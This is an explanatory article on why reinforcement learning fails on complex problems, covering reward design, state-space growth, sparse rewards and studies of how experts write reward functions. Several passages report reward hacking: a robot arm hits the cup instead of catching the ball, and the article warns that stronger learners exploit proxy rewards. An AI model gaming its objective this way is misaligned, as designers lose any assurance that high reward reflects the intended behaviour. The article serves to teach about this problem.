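# Why reinforcement learning fails on complex problems: reward design and the growth of the state space

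## What does a reinforcement learner get from its designer, and what must it discover?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The agent acts on an external environment, receives a reward after each action, and gradually shifts towards actions that lead to a larger total reward. Engineers have used the method to train Go programs, robot arms and, more recently, language models that work through reasoning problems.

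Reinforcement learning is attractive because the designer can leave the agent to work out how to do the task. In *Reinforcement Learning*, an early survey of the field published in 1996, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore called this promise "beguiling" but warned of "formidable computational obstacles".

### The learning loop

A robot on a five-by-five grid starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach a goal cell in the top right, much like the exercise in the Farama Foundation's tutorial *Create a Custom Environment*. A state is a situation the agent can be in, in this case the robot's cell, and the state space is the set of all 25 states. In every state the robot has four actions: up, down, left and right. A transition rule fixes what each action does. "Up" moves the robot one cell up unless a wall blocks it, in which case the robot stays put. After each step the reward function, a rule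 the designer writes, gives the robot 1 if it has just entered the goal and 0 otherwise. Reaching the goal ends the episode, and the robot returns to its starting corner to try again. The number of steps in an episode is its horizon.

Together, these states, actions, transitions and rewards form a Markov decision process. Transitions may be random (a wheel can slip), so they are generally described by the probability P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. The designer therefore has to include in the state anything from the past that still matters. For the plain grid, the robot's cell is enough. If the robot needed a key to enter the goal, the state would also have to record whether it was carrying the key, and there would be 50 states.

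A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. To compare policies one needs a single score for a whole run, and this is the return, the sum of the rewards with later ones usually discounted:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at step t, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The shortest route to the goal takes eight moves, so with γ at 0.9 its return is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. The return for a twenty-move route is about 0.14. Discounting therefore makes reaching the goal quickly part of the objective, although the reward function contains nothing about speed.

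Two further quantities do most of the work inside many algorithms. The value function V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s onwards under a given policy. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a first and follows the policy after that. For the best possible policy they fit together like this, with R(s, a) for the expected reward of the step:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over the possible next states s′

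V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) among the available actions

On the grid, a cell next to the goal has value 1, a cell two moves away has 0.9, and the starting corner has 0.48. In that corner, moving up has a Q-value of 0.48, while moving left has a Q-value of 0.43 because the robot hits the wall and wastes a step. A robot with the correct Q-function could pick the action with the highest Q-value in every cell, but learning those values from experience is the hard part.

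### Who knows what at the start

The designer writes the reward function and decides what goes into the description of the state. The designer also fixes the actions, the horizon and the discount factor, and these choices can change which behavior is best. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a small environment with a choice of three actions at the start, and compare the actions under three criteria while keeping the rewards the same. Over a horizon of five steps, the first action earns 6 and the others earn nothing. Over an unlimited future with γ at 0.9, the second action is best, with 59.0 against 58.5 for the third and 16.2 for the first. By long-run average reward, the third action is best.

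In the textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning Problem*, Poole and Mackworth (2023) give the agent only a list of possible states and a list of possible actions. It has to find out by acting what the actions do and where the reward is. The designer can read the reward function as a formula, but the agent only receives a number after it acts. The robot on the grid starts with 25 state labels and four actions, and no information that any two cells are neighbours or that any cell gives a reward.

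Poole and Mackworth use a small game, also on 25 cells, to show how much this hides from the learner. Prizes worth 10 appear in the corners. Monsters appear elsewhere and damage the agent, and an agent that is already damaged loses 10 at the next attack. One cell holds a repair station. The state consists of the agent's cell, the position of the prize (four corners or none) and whether the agent is damaged, which makes 25 × 5 × 2 = 250 states. A visit to the repair station brings no reward in itself, so it becomes worthwhile only once the agent has learned that being damaged leads to penalties and that the station repairs the damage. The agent has to discover both facts by chance while it is chasing prizes. A person reading the rules would see the point of the repair station at once, but the agent has no concept of damage, only 250 numbered states.

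How the designer describes the state can matter as much as the reward. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026) had a language model write short programs that computed what the agent observes, what reward it receives, or both. They trained an agent on each candidate program and fed the results back to the language model for another attempt. After 30 candidates, they retrained an agent from scratch ten times with the best one. They scored agents by the task metric, the designer's measure of success, which here was the share of episodes in which the agent completed the task. This metric can differ from the reward the agent trains on.

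In one task, an agent on a nine-by-nine grid had to put one object down next to another. Agents succeeded 19% of the time when only the reward was redesigned and 99% when the observations were redesigned too. The reward mattered more for a robot arm that had to follow a moving target. Redesigning only the observations left success at 0%, while redesigning only the reward raised it to 70%. Redesigning both gave 45%, which Jaswal and colleagues attribute to needlessly complicated observations. These are only a few tasks, with one search behind each of the main figures, so the pattern is more trustworthy than the exact percentages. The pattern is hard to explain by the number of states alone, because the nine-by-nine grid had the same cells and objects in every condition, and what changed was whether the agent's inputs explicitly included the relations between objects.

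### Rare rewards and late rewards

The grid robot's reward is sparse, meaning that it comes only at a rare event, in this case success. A dense reward gives information at most steps. The designer could add 0.1 to the robot's reward for every move that brings it closer to the goal and subtract 0.1 for every move away. Adding rewards of this kind to guide learning is called reward shaping.

The difference shows up in the first few minutes of training. There are 65,536 possible sequences of eight moves, and 70 of them reach the goal, so a robot that moves at random gets there in eight moves about once in 940 tries. Every try that falls short returns zero, however close it came. *Reinforcement Learning in Robotics* (Kober, Bagnell and Peters, 2013), a survey of robots that learn by trial and error, explains that a learner cannot tell which policy is better if the return never varies. Its example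 is a table tennis robot that is rewarded only for winning a match and might never earn that reward in its working life.

On a grid this small, longer episodes solve the problem because the robot will soon reach the goal by chance. They help less in larger rooms. Farama Foundation's *Empty*, a standard test environment, is nearly the same task. An agent in an empty room must reach a green square, and the reward is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed) for success and 0 for failure. The documentation recommends the small rooms for checking that an algorithm works and the large ones for experiments on sparse reward and exploration.

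Exploration means trying actions whose results are unknown in order to find better behaviour. Its opposite, exploitation, means using what has worked so far. Suppose the robot has found a fourteen-move route, worth about 0.25. If it sticks to that route, it will never find the eight-move one, but if it keeps wandering, it will never benefit from either. Kaelbling and colleagues observed that the right balance depends on how long the agent will go on acting, because settling early on something mediocre loses more reward over a longer run. A program that learns from labelled examples hardly faces this choice, because somebody else has already collected the data. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats the trade-off as a defining challenge of reinforcement learning.

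After reaching the goal once, the robot must still work out which of its earlier moves deserve the credit, which is called the credit assignment problem. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, illustrates the difficulty. After each step it moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards the reward just received plus γ times the best estimate for the next state. Suppose all the estimates start at zero, each update completely replaces the old estimate, and the robot repeats the same eight-move route. The first success changes only the estimate for the final move. The second changes the estimate for the move before it, from 0 to 0.9. The estimate for the starting corner does not change until the eighth success. Other methods carry the reward back along the whole route at once, but they credit every move on it, including detours. Kober and colleagues tie the difficulty of assigning credit directly to the horizon.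 They add that it grows with the number of separate parts in each action, since only two of a robot arm's seven joints may be responsible for its success.

### The two-part explanation

A common explanation for why reinforcement learning fails on complex tasks is that designers have no systematic way to write the reward function, and the states an agent must search multiply as the task grows. Failure here can mean that the agent learns too slowly to be useful, learns nothing, or learns the wrong behaviour well.

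Kober and colleagues had already grouped the obstacles to robot learning under four headings: "Curse of Dimensionality", "Curse of Real-World Samples", "Curse of Under-Modeling and Model Uncertainty" and "Curse of Goal Specification". The first and last are the two causes above. The mathematician Richard Bellman coined the first phrase in 1957 for the exponential growth of states with each added dimension. Kober and colleagues illustrate it with a robot that paddles a ball on a string: the positions and velocities of its seven joints and of the ball in space already make 20 dimensions. They call goal specification an often underestimated problem. The middle two curses concern the cost and wear of real trials and the errors of simulators. They mainly affect physical machines, though they make any slow search harder.

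One of the survey's own cases involves both causes. Kober and Peters wanted to teach a robot arm the children's game of ball-in-a-cup, in which the player swings a ball on a string upwards and catches it in a small cup. The obvious reward, 1 for a catch and 0 otherwise, gave the learner no information about how close it had come. They therefore based the reward on the smallest distance between ball and cup. The robot learned to hit the cup with the ball from below or from the side, which is easier than a catch and scored nearly as well. Earning high reward through behaviour the designer did not want is usually called reward hacking. To fix this, they based the reward on the horizontal distance between ball and cup when the ball came down past the rim, and set it to zero at all other times.

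That removed the loophole, but a swing that never lifted the ball above the rim now received no reward, so the learner had nothing to improve on. A person first had to guide the robot's arm through the motion. That demonstration still missed the cup by several centimetres, but starting from it, the robot made its first catch after 42 to 45 attempts and caught the ball regularly after 70 to 80.

The two causes are linked because the reward is also the agent's only guide through the state space. The less information it gives along the way, the more the agent must search. Adding hints to the reward shortens the search, but the designer can get each one wrong. Kober and colleagues wrote that the choice of reward can "make the difference between feasibility and an unreasonable amount of exploration".

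Recent papers still name reward design and large state spaces as obstacles. *Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Based Dexterous Manipulation on Humanoids* (2025), a paper on robot hands, describes the combination of high-dimensional observations, sparse rewards and goals without a well-defined reward function. *Asymptotically optimal reinforcement learning in Block Markov Decision Processes* (2025), a theoretical paper, starts from the observation that the size of the state space is often exponential in the number of parts of a system. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces both slow learning and undesirable behaviour to properties of the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) applies the same vocabulary to language models. It describes reasoning tasks as Markov decision processes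 with a very large set of discrete actions, which are the pieces of text a model can write, and with rewards that are often sparse or late.

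## Why is there no standard procedure for turning a goal into a reward function?

The engineers who taught a robot arm to play ball-in-a-cup knew exactly what they wanted, but still went through three reward functions to get it. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) defines the best reward function as the one that leads a particular learner to do best by a separate measure of success.

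### The reward design problem

In current notation, the designer wants

R* = the R in 𝓡 that maximises E[F(π_R)], where π_R = A(M, R)

R is a reward function, and 𝓡 is the set of reward functions the designer is willing to consider. M is the environment, with its states, actions and transitions. A is the learning algorithm, including all its settings and limits. Training A in M on R produces the policy π_R. F is the task metric, which scores that policy, and E[…] averages the score over chance and over environments if there are several. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for an automated search. Singh and colleagues applied F to the agent's whole life, so its mistakes during learning counted too.

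The goal enters this formula only through F, but the formula also includes A and M, so the same goal can call for different rewards. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulated world of 36 cells, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's score rose by one for each step on which it was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to the score, but the agent could not eat while thirsty, and after a drink thirst returned with probability 0.1 at every step.

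In one experiment, Q-learning agents ran for 75,000 steps on 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned one number to each combination of hunger and thirst. The most literal reward, positive when the agent was fed and zero otherwise, did very poorly. The best one gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry, so it penalised thirst even though the task metric does not measure it. The score peaked at a thirst penalty of 0.04, and rewards that made drinking too attractive left the agent little time to eat.

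An ideal planner would not need the penalty, because it would work out that water makes eating possible. Sorg (2011) argued more generally in *The Optimal Reward Problem* that extra rewards help when the learner's limits stop it from doing well on the designer's own objective. A chess program that struggles to learn from wins and losses alone might benefit from a reward for taking the opponent's queen. An agent with a poor model of certain situations can do better if the designer punishes it for entering them. A learner without those limits would need neither reward, so a designer who changes the algorithm may have to redesign the reward.

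The definition also provides no efficient way to find R*. Singh and colleagues tried every candidate, training agents from scratch for each one. This was feasible because their reward consisted of only four numbers.

### From a goal to numbers

Their search also needed a task metric that a program could compute, and often nobody has written one down. In Sorg's example, the designer of a self-driving car punishes crashes and rewards arrival, then finds the car driving on the hard shoulder, and only then realises that this matters. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that designers in many applications start with only descriptive guidelines. These designers are still working out F while they write R.

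A designer with a clear list of aims still has to combine them into one number. Suppose a delivery robot gets +10 for a delivery, −5 for each spill and −0.1 for each second. Without discounting, a careful trip of 80 seconds returns 10 − 8 = 2. A hurried trip of 20 seconds with one spill returns 10 − 5 − 2 = 3, so the robot learns to hurry. With these weights, a spill counts the same as 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50 seconds of delay, so the robot will accept a spill to save more than 50 seconds, even if the designer never considered this trade-off.

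Choosing different positive weights can change only the rate at which spills trade against time. If the penalty is b for a spill and c for each second, one spill counts as much as b/c seconds. Multiplying every weight by ten leaves this rate unchanged. The weights also determine how much risk the robot should accept. If a spill counts as much as 50 seconds, a shortcut that saves ten seconds is worth taking if it raises the chance of a spill by less than 20 percentage points.

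A huge penalty for spills doesn't solve the problem, because it can make never setting off the robot's best option. Suppose the penalty is 1,000,000, a normal trip takes 60 seconds, and the robot spills once in 10,000 trips. The expected return of a trip is then 10 − 6 − 100 = −96, where 10 is the reward for completing the trip, 6 is the time penalty, and 100 is the average spill penalty per trip. Standing still for a five-minute episode returns −30, which is higher.

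In his lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox recommends working out these break-even points and asking whether one agrees with them. He and his colleagues have done this for published self-driving car rewards. He also sketches a procedure, which he introduces under the words "There are no best practices!" The designer picks a few variables that separate success from failure, adds them up with weights, and adjusts the weights until the reward ranks gambles between outcomes as the designer would. This is probably the most useful advice available for writing a reward by hand, but it assumes that the designer can rank the gambles.

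Rewards also add up over time, so the natural approach of scoring each situation by how good it looks fails. Knox's example is a grid on which every move towards the goal earns 1 and every other move earns 0. These numbers look sensible, but on the five-by-five grid of the previous section, the direct route collects 8, while a robot that alternates between a step forward and a step back for 100 steps collects 50. A reward of −1 per step until the robot reaches the goal avoids this, because the return is then minus the number of steps taken. Knox reports that most of the experts in one study scored states one at a time. In the food-and-water world, someone doing this would surely give "fed and not thirsty" the highest score. The best reward function gave that state 0.5 and "fed but thirsty" 1.0, although the agent was so rarely fed that these two values mattered less than the others.

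Discounting also changes how much each outcome counts relative to the others. Knox points out that at ten steps a second, with γ at 0.99, a reward 46 seconds away counts for only 1% of its value. For the delivery robot, a spill one minute ahead would then reduce the return by about 0.01, the same as a tenth of a second of delay now.

Finally, a reward function returns a number in every state, including those the designer never considered. The delivery robot's reward does not mention vases, so the robot loses no reward by breaking one and will do so to arrive a second sooner. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes a robot whose designer expects only grass and dirt. When the robot meets lava, its terrain classifier produces an arbitrary label, the reward function turns that label into an arbitrary number, and the robot may drive in. A designer could check every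 state of a small grid by hand, but as the number of states grows, the reward becomes harder to check and the agent's search slows.

### What a reward can express

A separate question is whether a suitable reward always exists. The reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton stated in 2004, is that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when this is true. They describe a goal as a ranking of histories (sequences of observations and actions) and of gambles between histories. A reward function that looks only at the latest step, together with a discount factor, can reproduce the ranking if and only if the ranking meets five conditions:

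- Completeness: of any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, a 30% chance of A is better than a 30% chance of B when the other 70% is the same. This holds for any percentage.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
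- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that depends only on t.

The first four come from the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and they guarantee a utility u for every history. The fifth lets the designer split that utility into steps:

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

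The return in the previous section has this form, with the same γ at every step.

Ordinary goals can break these conditions. A designer who ranks avoiding spills strictly above saving time, so that no saving justifies any added risk, violates continuity. A cap on average spills violates independence. Suppose the slow route takes 100 seconds and never spills, the fast route takes 20 seconds and always spills, and the designer wants the fastest service with at most one spill in ten trips. If the designer must choose one route for every trip, only the slow one is allowed. But taking the fast route on 5% of trips and the slow one on the rest stays under the cap and is quicker than always taking the slow route, so mixing both options with the same slow trips reverses the preference. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the hypothesis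 does not accommodate values that a person cannot compare or measure on one scale.

The fifth condition fails if a second spill is worse than the first, for example because the customer loses patience. A reward based only on the current step can't take earlier spills into account. In this case, the designer can fix the problem by adding the number of earlier spills to the state.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) started from policies instead of histories. They proved that some tasks have no Markov reward, meaning one that depends only on the current step. One example requires the agent to take each of two actions in exactly one of two states. Suppose the delivery robot passes two junctions on every trip and reaches the second whichever way it turns at the first. The designer wants it to make one left turn and one right turn, in either order. Let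 a left turn earn a₁ at the first junction and a₂ at the second, and let a right turn earn b₁ and b₂.

| Policy | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|
| left, then right | yes | a₁ + b₂ |
| right, then left | yes | b₁ + a₂ |
| left, then left | no | a₁ + a₂ |
| right, then right | no | b₁ + b₂ |

The two acceptable returns add up to a₁ + a₂ + b₁ + b₂, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies return 10, the unacceptable ones average 10, so at least one of them must return 10 or more, matching or beating the policies the designer wanted. No choice of the four numbers avoids this. Discounting doesn't help, because it only rescales a₂ and b₂.

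If the state at the second junction also records the first turn, the problem disappears, because the designer can reward a turn that differs from the one before. Bowling and colleagues classify the example as a violation of their fifth condition, so the two groups agree on the mathematics but differ over what should count as a goal. Recording the first turn enlarges the state space, as the key did on the grid. Abel and colleagues raise a similar problem for rewards that depend on the whole history, because the number of possible histories grows very rapidly with their length. When they drew tasks at random in environments with a handful of states and actions, almost every setting produced some tasks that no reward function could express, and the share of these tasks grew as the acceptable policies became less alike.

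In practice, these limits are probably less of an obstacle than finding the reward values. Bowling and colleagues provide an algorithm that builds the reward from a ranking, but it has to sort about two short histories for every pair of observation and action and find a break-even gamble for each. Even with 250 observations and four actions, the designer would have to judge about 2,000 histories.

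### Is one number enough?

In their 2021 paper "Reward is enough", Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton made the bolder claim that abilities such as perception, language and social intelligence can all arise from maximising reward in a rich environment. They defended using a single number as the reward, arguing that it can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They also argued that solutions to specialised problems seldom generalise, while a solution to the general problem covers the special cases. Even if they are right about what a learner could become with a suitable reward, their claim does not include a method for writing one.

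Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept the claim for some abilities, such as imitation, but reject the use of a single number as the reward. One of their objections is that no weighted sum can select certain compromises. Suppose a robot can make ten deliveries a day to office A, ten to office B, or four to each because it loses time switching between them. With weights v and w, the three plans score 10v, 10w and 4v + 4w. The last is never the highest, so no weights lead the robot to serve both offices equally. A single-number reward need not be a weighted sum, however. A reward equal to the smaller of the two daily totals would select the even split, although the state would then have to include running totals. Changing the formula does not solve the problem of strict priorities, which Vamplew and colleagues also raise.

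They propose giving the agent a separate reward for each objective, so that it can learn about all of them and adapt quickly when priorities change. This helps a designer who expects to revise how heavily a spill is penalised, but the agent still needs a rule for choosing between a spill and a minute's delay. *Reward is not enough* (2022) goes further and rejects reward maximisation as a framework both for studying intelligence and for building safe agents.

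### Procedures for special cases

Roy (2024) concluded in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that reward specification has no universal solution and that designers must choose tools to suit each application. Some of those tools are fully mechanical but require a lot in advance.

If the designer already knows the right action in every state, the reward is trivial. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, give it as +1 for that action and −1 for any other. Abel and colleagues handle the harder case of several acceptable policies, which should all be equally good and better than the rest. Their method uses linear programming, a standard technique for finding the best numbers that satisfy a set of linear constraints. It runs in three steps:

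1. For each acceptable policy, and for each policy that differs from one of these in a single action, compute ρ(s), the expected discounted number of visits to each state s. The value of a policy is then the sum of ρ(s)R(s) over all states, which is linear in the unknown rewards R(s).
2. Require all acceptable policies to have equal value and every other policy on the list to fall short by at least ε.
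3. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is above zero, return those rewards. Otherwise, report that no suitable reward exists.

They tested the method on a small grid with a goal, a fire and a 35% chance of slipping. With the resulting reward, Q-learning quickly found one of the two acceptable policies, both very cautious near the fire. The usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire led to slightly different behaviour. But the method needs the exact transition probabilities and a list of acceptable policies, and a designer who has both already knows most of what the agent would learn. The resulting reward may also fail in a different environment, since Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. The method is more useful for checking whether any reward can express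 the task with a given state description.

Inverse reward design, the proposal of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, starts from a reward that the designer has already written and may have got wrong. The agent treats it as evidence about the goal and asks which true goals would have made it a sensible thing to write for the training environment. Let φ count how many cells of each terrain a path crosses, and let w be a list of weights, one per terrain, so that a path is worth w·φ. The probability that w is the true goal, given the written reward, is then proportional to

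P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of w before the agent sees the written reward. φ̃ is the average terrain count when the agent follows the written reward in training, so w·φ̃ measures how good that behaviour would be if w were the true goal. β represents how competent the designer is. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written.

Training contains no lava, so the lava count in φ̃ is zero and the lava weight has no effect on the formula. The agent therefore can't learn from the written reward whether lava is harmless or terrible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the agent sample possible goals and choose the path with the best worst case, which leads around the lava. In their simulations, this agent entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally. It did worse when the reward relied on a terrain classifier,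 which sometimes misclassified lava as the target.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that inverse reward design assumes we know the training environment, the set of rewards the designer chose from and how the agent behaves under each. It also assumes that the designer chose nearly the best of these rewards for training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that the true goal has to be close to a weighted sum of the features the agent can measure. Their agent avoids anything unfamiliar, including a pot of gold that the designer forgot to mention, so they expected that it would need to ask the designer questions.

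## What goes wrong when experts write reward functions by hand?

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues studied how experts write reward functions. Their results cast doubt on the assumption that designers come close to the best one.

Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. The designer writes a reward, trains an agent, watches what it does, changes the reward and starts again. Each trial tests the reward together with one learning algorithm and one group of settings, so the designer may end up with a reward that works only in that combination, a problem the researchers call overfitting.

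### A reward that suits one learner

They measured it in a variant of Singh and colleagues' food-and-water world, called Hungry Thirsty. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the task metric counts the steps on which the agent is fed, meaning it has just eaten. As before, a thirsty agent cannot eat, and the agent becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step. A reward function consists of four numbers, which give the reward for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither, in that order. Written this way, the task metric is [0, 0, 1, 1].

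Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 of these reward functions and ranked the rewards by the number of fed steps the agents collected during training. They then changed one setting, ranked the rewards again, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. τ ranged from 0.04 to 0.12 between pairs of discount factors (0.99, 0.8 and 0.5), and was 0.11 between two learning rates, which control how far each experience moves the agent's estimates. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.12 means that the two rankings put a pair of rewards in the same order 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

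One reward, [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], produced about 94,000 fed steps with a discount factor of 0.8 and about 13,000 with 0.99, averaged over 1,000 runs. Changing the discount factor can change which policy earns the highest return. The rankings were just as unstable across learning rates, which is more surprising because the learning rate doesn't change the objective. Some of that instability must be noise, since the full rankings rested on only ten runs per reward, and noise pulls τ towards zero.

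The choice of algorithm mattered too. Booth and colleagues trained agents with four algorithms on 107 rewards that experts had written by hand. The values of τ ran from −0.08 to 0.25. With the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], training with DDQN produced 232,055 fed steps, while training with A2C produced 107. In thirty further runs, the gap narrowed to roughly 139,000 against 15,000.

Tuning rewards by hand can also make research comparisons unfair. If a team tunes the reward while developing its own algorithm and then tests a rival algorithm on the same reward, the rival starts at a disadvantage unrelated to its quality.

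### Thirty experts on a small grid

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people an hour each to train the best agent they could in Hungry Thirsty. Participants chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings. Those whose agents placed in the top ten earned a $10 bonus. Food and water moved to new random corners for each agent, so the reward had to work in every layout. After the first 12 participants struggled on a six-by-six grid, the researchers gave the other 18 a four-by-four one.

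A reward counted as valid for a layout if the best policy under it collected as many fed steps as the best policy under the task metric. Of the 30 final rewards, 25 (83%) were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 (47%) were valid when they were as far apart as possible.

Most participants (83%) chose reward values by judging how good each state was in itself. One reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. Under the resulting reward, [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0], the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the values look sensible.

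The average reward per step shows why on the four-by-four grid, where food and water can be nine steps apart. (This calculation ignores discounting for simplicity.) An agent that stays at the water receives 0.3 per step for ten steps on average. It then becomes thirsty and receives −1 for one step before the next drink takes effect. Its average reward is (10 × 0.3 − 1) ÷ 11 = 0.18 per step.

Now suppose the agent goes for food and is lucky enough not to get thirsty on the way:

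- The drink and the walk to the food take ten steps at 0.3, which makes 3.
- It eats until thirst strikes, on average nine steps at 1.0 and one at −0.35, which makes 8.65.
- It walks back hungry and thirsty, nine steps at −1, which makes −9.

The total reward is 2.65 over 29 steps, or 0.09 per step, half of what the agent gets by staying put. On 61% of trips, the agent gets thirsty before it reaches the food and has to turn back without eating. Counting those trips, the average reward per step falls to −0.08.

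Lowering the 0.3 to 0 would not fix this reward. Staying at the water would then average −0.09, still better than −0.20 for fetching food, because the walk back loses more reward than the meal gains. The designer would also have to reduce the penalty for being hungry and thirsty, which looks like the most clearly correct of the four numbers. Only 30% of participants mentioned how rewards add up over time.

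Every participant could have used the task metric, [0, 0, 1, 1], as the reward, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97% of participants added their own hints to the reward. One said "I'll just assign some arbitrary small value" when choosing the value for being fed but thirsty.

To look for overfitting, Booth and colleagues took the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layouts. They retrained agents on all the rewards from these participants, using three standard algorithms. In 15 cases (68%), the participant had abandoned a reward that clearly beat the final one with at least one of the algorithms. One person dropped a reward that reached 138,092 fed steps with DDQN and submitted one that reached 1,031. But the threshold for a clear win was 20,000 extra fed steps over 5,000 episodes, or only four per episode,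 and each participant had several chances to meet it, so this finding is less firm than the one about invalid rewards.

Both results come from one toy world. All but one of the participants were students, including seven undergraduates, and they had only an hour. But they were given a task metric that fits in one line, which designers of real systems seldom have.

Two later studies, which share authors with the first, support the same conclusion. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) showed 11 practitioners pairs of rewards for Hungry Thirsty and asked which was better. The practitioners chose correctly 65% of the time, and 55% of them did no better than chance. When they were given a score for how well each reward agreed with a ranking of 12 example runs, they chose correctly 93% of the time. The researchers had picked pairs that are easy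 to misjudge. They had also built the ranking from the task metric, so the score nearly gave practitioners the answer.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners, all with a master's degree or a doctorate, to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must land between two flags. Participants could see example landings and the returns their weights gave them, but could not train an agent. Five of them worked without a score showing how well their reward agreed with an expert's preferences. They each made about 50 adjustments, and agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad 20% of the time on average. The standard error was also 20 percentage points, so one of the five rewards must have worked nearly every time and the other four almost never. The six who saw the score averaged 63%.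 The environment's default reward reached 100%.

This helps explain why practitioners rely on trial and error. Most of these experienced people could not tell, without training an agent, whether their reward would work.

### Rewards for self-driving cars

*Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) reviews 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving and examines ten of them in detail, mostly with help from the papers' authors. It presents eight sanity checks for a reward function, several of which need only pen and paper.

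| Question to ask of the reward | Result in the reviewed papers |
|---|---|
| Does it reward ways of driving as well as outcomes? | Yes in at least 13 of 19 |
| Does it rank trips as people would? | 7 of 9 put a crash halfway above staying parked |
| Does it tolerate too much risk? | All 9 tolerated more crashes than a drunk teenage driver has |
| Can the agent learn a loophole? | No catastrophic ones, but a racing agent clung to the middle of the track |
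| Does it leave out outcomes that matter? | Yes in all 10 |
| Does it count an outcome twice? | No total given |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | Yes in all 8 cases where they described the process |
| Is the published description incomplete? | Yes in 9 of 10 |

The comparison with staying parked takes a few lines of arithmetic. CARLA is an open driving simulator, and the paper that introduced it used this reward:

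metres of progress + 0.05 × km/h gained − 0.00002 × damage − 2 × share of the car on the pavement − 2 × share of the car in the opposite lane

Damage ranges from 0 to 1. If a car on a one-kilometre trip reaches 60 km/h, then swerves into the opposite lane halfway and is wrecked, it earns 500 for distance and 3 for speed, and loses 0.00002 for damage and 2 for entering the opposite lane. Its return is about 501. A car that stays parked gets 0, and one that arrives safely gets 1,003.

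Safe arrival still earns the highest reward, so a flawless driver could follow this reward function without harm. The mistake affects a driver that sometimes crashes, because setting off always earns more than staying parked, however often the trip ends in a crash. If the designer wanted driving to be worthwhile only with less than one crash per 1,000 kilometres, the crash penalty would have to be about a million.

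Another of the reviewed rewards, for crossing an intersection, does rank a crash below staying put. It gives −0.01 per 0.2-second step, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. A four-second crossing returns 0.8, a crash halfway returns −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second limit returns −1. Driving therefore returns more on average than waiting if the car completes more than about five crossings per crash.

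One reason to keep crash penalties low is that a beginner crashes constantly. With a penalty of a million, it would quickly learn never to move, like the delivery robot that stands still to avoid spills. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen. They suggest setting the true penalty at the level people want, but starting the training penalty much lower and raising it to the true level as the agent improves. None of the papers they examined closely separated the two penalties in this way.

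The reward functions in these papers were designed by trial and error, and they rewarded things that usually go with good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, not changing lanes, and overtaking. A penalty for changing lanes is harmless on most trips, but it does harm when the car ought to move away from someone driving erratically. Some forms of reward shaping are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, but none of the closely examined papers with shaped rewards discussed such a guarantee.

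### Why a better learner can do more damage

A reward of this kind may look fine while the learner is weak, because a weak learner finds only ordinary ways of driving, and among those, the ones with few lane changes may well be better. A stronger learner searches more widely and can find behaviour that scores well on the hint but badly on the goal.

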